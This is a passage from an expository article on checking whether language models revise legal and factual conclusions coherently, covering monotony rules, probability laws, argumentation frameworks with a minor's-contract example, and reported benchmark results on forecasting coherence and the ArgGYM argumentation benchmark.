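Self-defence creates a more practical problem. A careful model, asked whether a defendant who killed is guilty and whether the killing was in self-defence, might answer "guilty, on these facts" and "the file does not show whether it was self-defence". If the file is then updated to show that the killing was in self-defence, the model should acquit, but doing so breaks rational monotony because the model had never ruled self-defence out. To comply, it would have had to infer that there was no self-defence because the file didn't mention any. Kraus and colleagues would say that a presumption of guilt commits the reasoner to that inference. Many lawyers would prefer the model to report that the file leaves the question open.

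The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the status of rational monotony as controversial and notes that it sets a very high standard. An evaluator should not treat it as an invariant when the added fact could be an exception. If someone has already established that the fact bears on none of the conditions of the rule used to reach the answer, that is enough to forbid a change of answer without rational monotony.

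### When confirming one conclusion removes another

Cautious monotony is a much weaker requirement. Suppose a file reports that Dana's lease ended on 30 June and that a neighbour saw a removal van outside the flat that day. A model infers that Dana moved out on 30 June and owes no rent for July. The evaluator then adds the move-out date to the file as a stated fact. If the model now answers that Dana owes rent for July, it violates the rule, because it has withdrawn a conclusion after being told something it had already inferred. The rule does not restrict the model's answer if the file instead adds that Dana left furniture behind and kept the keys, since the model had not inferred that.

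Kraus and colleagues take their argument for the rule from the logician Dov Gabbay. A was reason enough to believe C, and A already led the reasoner to expect B, so learning B should not overturn C. Together with cut, the rule implies that A and A ∧ B support exactly the same conclusions, so confirming an expected fact changes none of them.

Some respectable systems of reasoning break this rule, despite the persuasive case for it. David Makinson showed that default logic breaks it even with defaults of the simplest kind. Suppose a detective presumes by default that the butler did it, but presumes that it was not the butler if the culprit is either the butler or the cook. With no evidence, the detective applies the first default and concludes that the butler did it, which implies that the culprit is the butler or the cook. The second default can no longer apply, because its conclusion would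 contradict what the detective already believes.

Now a reliable source states that the culprit is the butler or the cook. The detective had already inferred this from the butler's guilt, but now it no longer depends on that inference. The detective can therefore start with the more specific default and conclude that the cook did it. Default logic also allows the original reasoning, so the butler's guilt follows on one line of reasoning but not the other. Confirming B, that it was the butler or the cook, has removed C, that it was the butler.

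Case-based reasoning supplies a counterexample closer to law. Paulino-Passos and Toni proved that their method for predicting outcomes from precedents, which the homicide example introduced, is not cautiously monotonic. The method starts from a presumption against liability. A precedent counts against a less detailed one with the opposite outcome, provided that the new case has all its facts and no more detailed precedent defeats it in turn. Four precedents are enough to produce the failure:

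| Facts of the precedent | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Took goods | Liable |
| Took goods, owner consented | Not liable |
| Damaged a fence | Liable |
| Damaged a fence, emergency | Not liable |

Suppose Kim took goods with the owner's consent and damaged a fence when there was no emergency. The consent precedent cancels the ground based on the goods, but nothing cancels the ground based on the fence, so the method predicts that Kim is liable. Lee's case is the same, except that Lee damaged the fence in an emergency. The emergency cancels the ground based on the fence too, so the method predicts that Lee is not liable.

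A court then decides Kim's case as predicted, and the decision enters the case base. Kim's case shares more facts with Lee's than the consent precedent does, and its outcome is the opposite of the precedent's, so it defeats the precedent. The original decision about taking goods applies again, and the method now predicts that Lee is liable. Nothing in the law seems to justify this. Kim was liable because of the fence, for which Lee has an excuse, but the case base records only facts and outcomes, not the reason for each decision.

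Paulino-Passos and Toni treat the failure as a fault to repair. Their later paper, *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2021), explains why. If current case law already settles two cases and a court decides one of them accordingly, people would expect the outcome of the other to stay the same. The repaired method ignores decisions that could already be predicted from earlier cases, so it would leave out the decision against Kim, and Lee would remain free of liability. The proof concerns added precedents, not added facts, so it applies most directly to tests that add precedents to a prompt.

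The 2021 paper also shows that if a reasoner always gives exactly one definite answer to every question, then satisfying any one of cautious monotony, cut and rational monotony means satisfying all three. A reasoner who must say "yes" or "no" cannot leave B open, so it infers B whenever it does not infer ¬B, which makes the two monotony rules equivalent. An evaluator who forces yes-or-no answers therefore adopts the disputed rule, rational monotony, along with the more widely accepted cautious monotony, whereas allowing "cannot tell" as an answer keeps the two rules distinct.

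Doubts about cautious monotony extend beyond particular systems. Rott (2004), in *A counterexample to six fundamental principles of belief formation*, argues that several of the field's most cherished principles are not valid for common-sense reasoning. A statement can also convey more than its content. If Dana's landlord volunteers in a rent dispute that Dana left on 30 June, a reader may wonder why the landlord mentions it and reasonably revise other beliefs too.

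An evaluator can therefore call a violation of cautious monotony an error only in some cases. The clearest case is when A logically implies B, because A and A ∧ B are then equivalent and left logical equivalence requires the same conclusions from both. According to Kraus and colleagues, every nonmonotonic system proposed up to 1990 satisfied that rule, along with reflexivity and right weakening. Testing such cases can still catch real mistakes. For example, a model that knows Tweety is a penguin should not conclude that Tweety flies when the prompt adds that Tweety is a bird, even though the word "bird" suggests it. When B is only a defeasible conclusion, a violation is a good reason to check whether the model had inferred B from C, as the detective did, and whether it only narrowly answered "yes" to either question.

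### False alarms from cut-offs

Many yes-or-no answers summarise a degree of confidence. Suppose a model answers "yes" when it considers a statement at least 90% likely. Let P(B|A) stand for the probability of B given A, and suppose that P(B|A) and P(C|A) are both 0.9. B can fail 10% of the time and C can fail 10% of the time. If they never fail together, both are true 80% of the time, so

P(C|A ∧ B) = P(B ∧ C|A) / P(B|A) = 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.889.

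This is below 0.9. The model accepted B and C, and on learning that B was true it correctly stopped accepting C.

A raffle with ten tickets and one winner produces these figures. Each ticket has a 90% chance of losing, so the model accepts that tickets 1 and 2 will each lose. If it learns that ticket 1 has lost, the chance that ticket 2 will lose drops to 8 in 9, or about 89%. If the model then stops accepting that ticket 2 will lose, a check based on cautious monotony would wrongly report an error.

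For other rules on the list, the probability of the required conclusion can fall even lower. The next table shows how low it can go when every premise just meets the 0.9 cut-off. The table includes the "and" rule, which Kraus and colleagues derive from the others and which says that if A ⊢ B and A ⊢ C, then A ⊢ B ∧ C.

| Rule | Lowest coherent probability of the required conclusion |
|---|---|
| Cautious monotony | 0.889 |
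| Or | 0.818 |
| Cut | 0.81 |
| And | 0.80 |

Reflexivity, left logical equivalence and right weakening hold at any probability cut-off, because a premise has probability 1 given itself, equivalent premises give a conclusion the same probability, and a statement is never more probable than something it implies.

Repeating the "and" rule leads to the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg made famous. Taking the ten tickets one at a time, the model concludes that each will lose. Joining these conclusions gives "every ticket will lose", which contradicts the known fact that one will win. Each conclusion was reasonable on its own, so the error is treating high probability as certainty. A large enough lottery produces the same contradiction at any cut-off below 1.

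For cautious monotony, the size of the possible false alarm depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off t is above one half, P(C|A ∧ B) can be as low as 2 − 1/t. At t = 0.99 this is 0.9899, so the probability of C can properly fall only slightly below the cut-off. At t = 0.51 it is about 0.04. This is a problem for law, because civil courts in many countries find facts on the balance of probabilities, which people usually read as "more likely than not". If a court finds two facts at 51% each, proof of one could properly make the other very unlikely. A check based on cautious monotony therefore gives almost no grounds for objecting to such findings.

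One way to keep all six rules is to use "normally" only for probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, as in the logic Ernest Adams developed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the defaults people use are far less reliable than that, since many birds can't fly.

Another way is to change the condition for accepting a statement. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski, 2025) studies a proposal by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. A statement is stable if its probability would stay above the cut-off after the reasoner learned anything consistent with it, and the reasoner accepts only what follows from a stable statement. "Ticket 1 will lose" is not stable, because learning that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2 would reduce its probability to one half. The reasoner therefore accepts nothing about individual tickets, and the paradox disappears.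 The drawback is that this way of reasoning violates "or", although it obeys rational monotony.

Mierzewski also reports a theorem by Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin that no acceptance rule meeting a few minimal conditions makes the best-known theory of belief revision agree with the way probabilities change on new evidence. This suggests that the difficulty does not come only from the choice of cut-off. An evaluator can ask for the probability itself to avoid false alarms from cut-offs.

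### Rules for graded answers

The laws of probability allow a reasoner to change its mind, but they limit how far it can move and in response to what. The most useful one here is the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A|B) P(B) + P(A|¬B) P(¬B).

Suppose A means that a defendant was at the scene of a crime and B means that phone records will place the defendant's phone elsewhere. A model gives B a probability of 0.3. It puts A at 0.2 if the records do so and at 0.8 if they don't. Its probability for A before seeing any records must then be

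0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.06 + 0.56 = 0.62.

The model may properly change its answer from "probably there" (0.62) to "probably not there" (0.2) when the records arrive. But if it had given A a probability of 0.9 beforehand, the four numbers could not all be right.

Bayes' rule links the two directions of a conditional probability:

P(A|B) P(B) = P(B|A) P(A).

In the example, both sides must equal 0.06. If the evaluator asks how likely such phone records are for a defendant who was at the scene, the model's output should be 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10.

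The law of total probability also limits large reversals. Since P(A|¬B) cannot exceed 1, the law implies that

P(B) ≤ (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(A|B)).

A model that is 90% confident of A can coherently drop to 20% on learning B only if it had assigned B a probability of at most 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5%. If it had assigned B a probability of 50%, its confidence in A could fall no lower than 80%. This limit keeps the sound part of cautious monotony, that expected news should not overturn a confident conclusion, without the false alarms.

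For the same reason, a coherent reasoner cannot expect its confidence to rise or fall on average. In the example, the model expects a fall of 0.42 with probability 0.3 and a rise of 0.18 with probability 0.7, which cancel out. An evaluator can test this over many questions by asking the model for a forecast, the probability of each possible piece of news, and its revised forecast after each piece. The model is incoherent if the revised forecasts, weighted by those probabilities, are on average higher or lower than the original ones. Using real news tests something different, because a coherent model's forecasts can also drift in one direction if its estimates of which news will arrive are poor.

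All these checks require care over how B is defined and which question is asked. The laws of probability govern the probability of A supposing B is true, but a test often adds B to the prompt as a report, which may carry extra information, such as that the police thought the records worth requesting. The evaluator can avoid this problem by defining B as "the file reports these records" throughout. The question must also be one that a probability can sensibly answer, such as whether the defendant was at the scene. Whether the stated facts amount to theft is often a question about what the law requires, and a model that answers 70% may be expressing doubt about the law, the wording or how a judge is likely to act.

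### Coherence checks on forecasts

Researchers have tested these laws mainly on forecasts, whose correct answers nobody can know yet. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 questions in 1,220 versions. They checked whether the probabilities of an event and its negation added up to 1, whether paraphrases received the same forecast, and whether answers obeyed Bayes' rule. They also checked whether forecasts moved in only one direction for quantities that can only rise or only fall. For example, the number of people who have ever climbed Everest can't fall between 2028 and 2032. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

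| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on every check except Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues suggested that more complex checks might keep exposing failures as models improve. This comparison is weaker than it appears in the table, because the checks score violations differently. For negation, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to a total that differs from 1 by more than 0.2. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as strong.

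The researchers also tried to improve GPT-4's consistency by prompting. When they told it to state the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But strong violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. The Bayes test had only 51 sets of questions, so that increase is about five sets.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced the separate scores with measures that apply to every check. One treats the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market that adjusts to each trade, and measures the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. For an event with forecast p and a negation with forecast q, the guaranteed profit is

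−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but score about 0.057. The higher score is sensible because an error of ten percentage points matters more when one of the forecasts is close to certainty. The other measure is the number of standard deviations between the model's answers and those of a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often the event occurs.

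They applied ten checks to models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. Some questions came from prediction websites and others from news articles. All the outcomes were known by the time of the analysis, so the researchers could test whether incoherent models also forecast worse. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. The next table gives results for five of the checks, using the betting measure. A positive correlation means models with larger violations were less accurate.

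| Check | o1-mini failures, website questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation with forecasting error, website | Correlation with forecasting error, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event is no likelier than what it implies | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A and B) equals P(A) times P(B given A) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
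| Law of total probability | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The failure rates come from a model that newer ones have long surpassed, and with a threshold this strict, some failures may be random variation between answers. The correlations with forecasting error are more interesting. Violations of the multiplication rule for conditional probability correlated closely with it, more so than the models' error rates on a general knowledge test, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Combining all ten checks gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 using the betting measure, and 0.85 and 0.66 using the simulation measure.

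These figures come from about a dozen forecasters, several of which are the same model with different prompts. With ten checks, two measures and two sets of questions, there were 40 correlations, so some would look impressive by chance. The correlations are also unstable. On the website questions, the correlation for the law of total probability check was 0.20 by the betting measure and 0.77 by the simulation measure, even though both used the same answers.

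Paleka and colleagues then tested whether making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. They built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until no trader could profit from them. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. They point out that a forecaster who gives every event a probability of 50% would pass the checks for negation, paraphrase and total probability.

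## Working out which conclusions should change from arguments and counterarguments

The rules for defaults and probabilities limit which combinations of answers a model may give, but they seldom determine the right answer to a particular question. If an evaluator can list the arguments on each side and which ones attack which, a short calculation gives the expected answer before and after new information arrives. The calculation also covers reinstatement, where a conclusion returns because the argument that defeated it is itself defeated.

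### Calculating which arguments stand

The method comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. The arguments have no internal structure, so a framework is a diagram of points joined by arrows.

In Dung's theory, a reasoner should accept an argument only if the reasoner can answer every attack on it. An argument A is acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. In a finite framework, the evaluator finds it by starting with the empty set and applying F until nothing new appears:

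∅, F(∅), F(F(∅)), …

F(∅) contains exactly the arguments that have no attackers, because the empty set contains no arguments to counter an attack. Applying F again adds the arguments that these defend, and each further application extends the set in the same way. The sets never shrink, because a set still defends the same arguments after more are added to it.

The same calculation is easier by hand with three labels, which Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, define as "in" for accepted, "out" for rejected and "undecided" for neither:

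1. Label an argument "in" if it has no attackers.
2. Label an argument "out" if at least one "in" argument attacks it.
3. Label an argument "in" if all its attackers are "out".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no label changes, then label the remaining arguments "undecided".

Pollock held that a conclusion is warranted if it is supported by what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an "ultimately undefeated argument". The labels make "ultimately" precise, since an argument can have a defeater and still end up "in".

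### A contract that binds, fails to bind and binds again

Suppose a legal system has three rules. A signature normally binds the signer. A contract normally does not bind a minor, and this rule takes priority over the rule about signatures. The protection for minors does not apply to contracts for necessaries, such as food and clothing. Real legal systems differ on these points, so a test prompt should state the rules. They produce three arguments about a person called Sam:

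- A: Sam signed the contract, so Sam is bound.
- B: Sam was a minor, so Sam is not bound. B attacks A.
- C: The contract was for necessaries, so the protection for minors does not apply. C attacks B.

| Information so far | Labels | Is Sam bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Sam signed | A in | Yes |
| Sam signed and was a minor | B in, A out | No |
| Sam signed, was a minor and bought necessaries | C in, B out, A in | Yes |

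The correct answer changes twice, from "yes" to "no" and back to "yes", and a consistency check can require both changes. A model that answers "yes, yes, yes" doesn't account for Sam's age, while one that answers "yes, no, no" accounts for the exception but not the limit on it. The check has to include the middle answer, because comparing only the first and last would pass the model that didn't account for Sam's age.

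Another test is to present the facts in both orders, which catches a model that has learned to reverse its answer whenever the prompt adds a fact. If the prompt mentions the necessaries before Sam's age, the correct answer is "yes" at every stage, because C is already present when B appears. The final answer must be the same in both orders, since the grounded extension depends only on which arguments are present.

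An evaluator can also lengthen the chain by adding a fourth rule, that clothes are not necessaries for a minor who already has plenty. Learning that Sam has a full wardrobe then defeats C, which restores B and removes A again. In a chain where each argument attacks only the one before it, the first argument is "in" if the number of arguments is odd and "out" if it is even.

Sartor gives an example with the same structure, based on simplified rules from the Italian civil code. People who culpably damage someone else's property are liable, but people who lack capacity are not. Incapacity does not excuse people who brought it on themselves, for instance by taking illegal drugs. Testing a model on both examples helps show whether it can follow the structure or only reproduces the law on minors from its training data.

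Sometimes the correct answer after a counterargument is "cannot tell". *Computational Argumentation* (Prakken, 2025) describes a dispute over whether newspapers may report a politician's illness. One side argues that they may not publish private information without consent. The other replies that the politician is a cabinet minister, that the illness might affect the minister's work, and that newspapers may publish anything of public significance. At this point neither principle has priority, so neither conclusion is justified. The first side then argues that privacy takes priority because the illness is unlikely to affect the minister's work, which restores the original conclusion. The correct answers to whether newspapers may publish are therefore "no", "cannot tell" and "no", in that order, so the test has to allow "cannot tell".

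Prakken also points out that new information never stops an argument from being an argument, but can only add counterarguments. An evaluator can use this by asking the model for the reasons on each side as well as the answer. After Sam's age is revealed, the model should still list the signature as a reason for holding Sam to the contract. If it omits the signature, it may have no argument to reinstate at the next stage.

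### Building arguments from rules and premises

Dung's theory starts from a finished diagram and does not explain where the arrows come from. ASPIC+, a framework for constructing arguments, supplies that explanation. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) describes how it builds arguments from two kinds of rule. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true, as in deduction, while a defeasible rule only creates a presumption. Premises are either axioms, which nobody may dispute, or ordinary premises, which further evidence can call into question.

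Their running example concerns whether John was in Holland Park, and therefore in London, one morning. The next table sets it beside the contract.

| Attack | What it targets | John in Holland Park | Sam's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining | An ordinary premise | Jan reports meeting John in Amsterdam, against the bare premise that John was in the park | An expert says that the signature is forged |
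| Rebutting | The conclusion of a defeasible rule | The same report, against a conclusion drawn from having seen John in the park | Sam was a minor, so Sam is not bound |
| Undercutting | The step from premises to conclusion | Jan is John's friend and has a reason to lie, because John is a robbery suspect | The contract was for necessaries, so the rule about minors does not apply |

An undermining or rebutting attack succeeds only if the target is not stronger than the attacker, so ASPIC+ also needs a ranking of rules and premises. Arguments A and B contradict each other, but only B's attack succeeds, because the rule about minors has priority. Undercutting needs no such ranking, at least in Sartor's account, because the argument under attack does not contradict its undercutter.

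No attack can target a strict step directly. So whatever else the prompt adds, a model has made an error if it accepts that John was in Holland Park and that Holland Park is in London but denies that John was in London.

### Invariants for a single set of answers

Modgil and Prakken credit Caminada and Amgoud (2007) with turning this idea into general requirements on the conclusions that a reasoner accepts together. Let S be a set of accepted conclusions, and let Cl(S) be S plus everything that follows from it by strict rules alone. The requirements are:

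- Closure: Cl(S) = S.
- Direct consistency: S does not contain both a statement and its negation.
- Indirect consistency: Cl(S) does not contain both a statement and its negation.

Suppose a model accepts that Sam signed on 1 March, that Sam was 17 that day, and that everyone who signed that day was at least 18. No two of these answers contradict each other, so the set passes direct consistency. But the first and third strictly imply that Sam was at least 18, which contradicts the second, so the set fails indirect consistency. Closure catches omissions, so a model fails it if it accepts that Sam was 17 and the strict rule that anyone under 18 is a minor, but answers "cannot tell" when asked whether Sam was a minor.

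These checks take little work to run because they need neither an answer key nor a second version of the input. However, the evaluator has to keep defeasible rules out of Cl(S). Closing the set under "a signature binds the signer" would require the model to conclude that Sam is bound by the contract despite Sam's age. The evaluator should also ask what the information establishes, not what is likely, to avoid the lottery paradox. The questions should all go in one prompt, because a model may properly take different sides of an open dispute in separate prompts.

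A formal system can break these requirements if its user chooses the rules carelessly. Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, show that their version of ASPIC+ meets them "under some assumptions". For example, suppose one piece of evidence suggests that Sam was 17 and another suggests that Sam belonged to a club. Strict rules state that a 17-year-old is a minor and that no member of the club is a minor. The conclusions that Sam was a minor and that Sam was not both come from strict steps, so neither argument can rebut the other. Nothing attacks the conclusions about Sam's age and membership either, so the system accepts both that Sam was a minor and that Sam was not.

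The remedy is to add the contrapositives of the strict rules, such as "a minor is not a member of the club". The arguments about Sam's age and Sam's membership can then attack each other's claims. Contraposition is safe here because the rules are strict. An evaluator who computes expected answers with software should check them for consistency and closure before using them to mark a model.

### Where formal systems disagree about the answer

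Some frameworks have no agreed solution, and the simplest is two arguments that attack each other. In an example from Sartor, one expert says smoking caused a patient's cancer, another says it did not, and nothing favours either expert. The grounded extension is empty, so both arguments are undecided. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that do not attack each other and that counterattack every outside argument attacking them. Here there are two, one for each expert. A cautious reasoner withholds judgement, while a bolder one may adopt either position.

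The law often settles such a case by other means. Sartor notes that a judge must resolve a conflict over what the law is by giving one side priority. If the conflict concerns a fact that a party needs to establish, the court treats the fact as unproved. So even if there is no agreed answer to whether smoking caused the cancer, the court finds that the claimant has not proved it did.

It is harder to decide whether to accept a conclusion when two conflicting arguments lead to it. Suppose one witness says that Sam signed the contract in Paris, and another, equally reliable, says that he signed it in Lyon. Either way, he signed it in France. On the grounded approach, each testimony defeats the other, so neither can support that conclusion. On the preferred approach, Sam signed in Paris in one extension and in Lyon in the other, so the conclusion that he signed in France holds in both.

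Logicians call this a floating conclusion and disagree about whether to accept it. The philosopher John Horty argues for caution because the witnesses contradict each other, so at least one of them is wrong, and a reasoner may have no good ground for relying on the point they share. Prakken defends floating conclusions. He argues that the examples which make them look unsafe introduce a further reason to distrust the sources, which the reasoner should state as a separate argument. Both positions seem reasonable, and an evaluator can write a fair test without choosing between them.

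Methods for evaluating arguments can also disagree about which ones to accept. In a graph that Baroni and colleagues use, a and b attack each other, both attack c, and c attacks d. The grounded approach leaves all four undecided, but d belongs to both preferred extensions. One extension contains a and the other contains b, and either argument defeats c, the only argument that attacks d.

Preferences cause a different kind of disagreement. Suppose the only evidence of Sam's age is a neighbour's vague recollection, and the contract was not for necessaries. The argument against holding Sam to the contract then has two defeasible steps. The first infers from the recollection that Sam is a minor, and the second infers from this that Sam is not bound. Suppose also that the rule about minors is the strongest, the rule about signatures comes next, and "trust a vague recollection" is the weakest.

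The last-link principle compares only the final defeasible rules of the two arguments. The rule about minors is stronger than the rule about signatures, so Sam is not bound. The weakest-link principle compares all their defeasible rules and ordinary premises. In the elitist version, an argument is weaker if it contains a rule weaker than every rule on the other side. The argument from Sam's age is then weaker because it relies on the recollection, so Sam is bound. In the democratic version, an argument is weaker if each of its rules is weaker than some rule on the other side. The signature argument is weaker by this definition, so Sam is not bound.

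Sartor adopts last-link for law. This usefully keeps the priority between legal rules separate from the quality of the evidence, but it also lets a poorly supported fact trigger a high-priority rule. Weakest-link seems better suited to a chain of purely factual inferences, where one bad step should weaken everything after it.

### Marking answers when several are defensible

If a task leaves such choices open, the evaluator should penalise only answers that are wrong under every reading the task allows. A reading here is a choice of how to treat unresolved conflicts and how to compare arguments. Let R be the set of readings the task allows and Aᵣ(x) the answers that reading r permits for input x. An answer y is an error only if

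y ∉ Aᵣ(x) for every r in R.

The evaluator should also accept "cannot tell" whenever the readings give different answers. Otherwise, in the case of the neighbour's recollection, the rule would accept both "bound" and "not bound" but penalise "cannot tell", the only answer that reflects the disagreement between the readings.

This policy prevents false alarms at the cost of missing errors, as the next table shows for questions with three possible answers.

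| Question | Defensible answers | Share of random guesses that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is Sam bound, given the signature, Sam's age and the necessaries? | Yes | 2 in 3 |
| Was the contract signed in France? | Yes, cannot tell | 1 in 3 |
| Is Sam bound, given the neighbour's recollection? | Yes, no, cannot tell | None |
| Did smoking cause the cancer? | Yes, no, cannot tell | None |

A model that answers "cannot tell" about France may have weighed the conflict between the witnesses, or it may have missed that Paris and Lyon are in the same country. It passes the check either way. The last two questions cannot detect any error on their own.

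Evaluators can catch some errors that single questions miss by asking pairs of questions with the same structure and requiring a single reading that permits both answers. A model then fails if it answers "yes" about France and "cannot tell" about an exactly parallel case, even though each answer is defensible alone. The evaluator needs to be confident that the cases are parallel, since a detail that makes one witness more credible would justify different answers.

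It is usually better to choose questions on which the readings agree. Dung proved that every preferred extension contains the whole grounded extension, so the two approaches can disagree only about arguments that the grounded calculation leaves undecided. If a framework is finite and its arrows never form a loop, the calculation decides every argument, because each argument's label depends only on arguments further back along the arrows. The contract example has this form once the rule about minors has priority, so an evaluator can mark it strictly.

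The other solution is to state in the prompt which interpretation to use. Every question then has one correct answer, but the test partly measures whether the model can follow an unfamiliar convention.

### How well models follow the calculation

*ArgGYM*, published in September 2026, states the reading this way and applies it to problems that software generates from ASPIC+ rules. In two of its twelve tasks, the model must translate a description into formal rules or recover the chain of support for a claim. In four others, it must explain why a claim fails, give the status of claims under one or several approaches, or predict the effects of an update. In the remaining six, it must change the rules or preferences so that chosen claims hold or fail.

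The fixed test set has 1,440 problems, two for each combination of task, level of structure (fifteen in all), last-link or weakest-link, and elitist or democratic comparison. To check the answer key, the researchers recomputed 11,400 sets of rules with a second, separately written program. The two programs gave the same status for every claim under the grounded approach and the same answers to all 600 questions about other approaches. Marking the models with the second program changed no overall score by more than 0.1 percentage points. This agreement is good evidence that the software calculates correctly, but not that ASPIC+ is the right account of good reasoning.

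The task closest to a consistency check gives the model a set of rules and an update. The model has to list every claim whose status changes and give its new status. Each problem also includes claims that the update leaves alone. The partial score combines precision, the share of the model's listed changes that are right, with recall, the share of the real changes that it listed correctly:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

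Unwarranted reversals lower precision and missed revisions lower recall, so a model cannot score well by always changing its answers or by never changing them.

| Model, at its best overall setting | All tasks, fully correct | Status of claims, fully correct | Effects of an update, fully correct | Effects of an update, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 61.7% | 86.7% | 98.3 |
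| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 32.5% | 64.2% | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 34.2% | 46.7% | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 35.8% | 15.0% | 71.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 15.8% | 5.0% | 34.5 |

The best model tested can do most of this reasoning. The researchers did not test Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones, so the table does not show how well the strongest systems perform. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets nearly every change right, yet makes a mistake somewhere in more than a third of the problems. An evaluator who asks about only one claim after an update will usually miss such a mistake, and should ask about every claim that the update could affect.

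In a sample of failed answers to the analysis tasks, 82.6% contained at least one wrong judgement, and only 0.1% were correct answers in the wrong format. The claims whose status models misjudged tended to be at the end of a long derivation or to have "undecided" as their correct status. Models may therefore be least reliable on the questions where formal systems disagree.

Many models also did better under last-link than weakest-link. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, scored 92.9% under last-link and 71.8% under weakest-link. The two halves contain different problems, so the principle may not explain the whole gap. To test its effect, the researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, 60 weakest-link problems about the status of claims, then posed the same problems under last-link. Its score rose from 16.7% to 26.7%. Switching last-link problems to weakest-link lowered its score by 3.3 points,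 which could easily be chance.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B on newly generated problems, rewarding it mainly for fully correct answers. Its success rate on 1,440 unseen problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. It also improved by 32.2 points on levels harder than any in its training. Most of the gain came from the six tasks that involve changing the rules or preferences, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On the six analysis tasks, it rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%.

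Consistency checks depend on the analysis skills, which improved least. The training also barely improved revision in ordinary language. On Belief-R, which tests whether models withdraw conclusions when new evidence warrants it, the model almost never did so before or after training. Scores rose by one or two points on three other tests of defeasible reasoning, and fell by two points on a fourth test's yes-or-no questions about such reasoning. This was a single training run on a small model, so larger models might transfer more of what they learn.

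### Translating ordinary text into arguments

The calculation depends on a diagram that someone has to draw, and one missing arrow can reverse the expected answer. If the person who prepares the contract example overlooks the attack from C on B, the calculation gives "not bound" for the final stage, and the check marks every correct answer for that stage as wrong. Running a second program on the same diagram will not catch the error, because it will compute the same wrong answer.

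*ArgGYM* mostly avoids the problem by presenting its theories in symbols. One task requires translating from English, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 99.2% of it. But the English comes from templates that mark each statement as an axiom or an ordinary premise, mark each rule as strict or defeasible, and show which rule has priority. Lawyers and witnesses don't label their statements this way. As Sartor notes, arguments in natural language also usually leave out some of the premises they need, so the translator has to supply them.

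The same text can reasonably be translated in several ways. In the dispute about the minister's illness, Prakken asks whether the second speaker is pointing out an exception to the privacy principle or reinterpreting what the principle meant all along. Prakken thinks this is hard to answer in general, although treating it as an exception is often more natural. The choice affects the expected answers. If the principle never covered ministers, the first conclusion rested on a misreading, and a model that rejected it from the start made no mistake. Baroni and colleagues add that even a fully formal set of rules can yield different diagrams, depending on how the user constructs arguments from it.

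Evaluators can avoid some of this by drawing the diagram first and then writing a short story that expresses it. They ask people who have not seen the diagram to identify the arguments and attacks in the story, and rewrite the story if those readers recover a different diagram. These stories will be more explicit than real case files, so success on them does not guarantee success on real files.

At least two people should independently translate each existing text into a diagram, and the expected answers should be computed from both diagrams. If the answers match, differences between the diagrams don't affect the check. If they don't match, and discussion shows that neither translator made a mistake, the evaluator can treat the diagrams as two readings of the text and penalise only answers that are wrong under both. A language model can draft the diagram, but it should not be the model under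 test, because a model that overlooks an exception when answering the question is likely to leave it out of the diagram too.

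## Deriving checks from decided cases

To work out which arguments stand, an evaluator needs a list of rules and a ranking of them, and in many disputes the law provides neither. Statutes rarely specify whether a company's carelessness with its own secret outweighs a rival's deceit. Lawyers therefore look for earlier cases in which a court weighed the two, and an evaluator can do the same. A single decision settles the outcome of some other possible cases, and each of those cases yields an invariant.

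### What one decision settles

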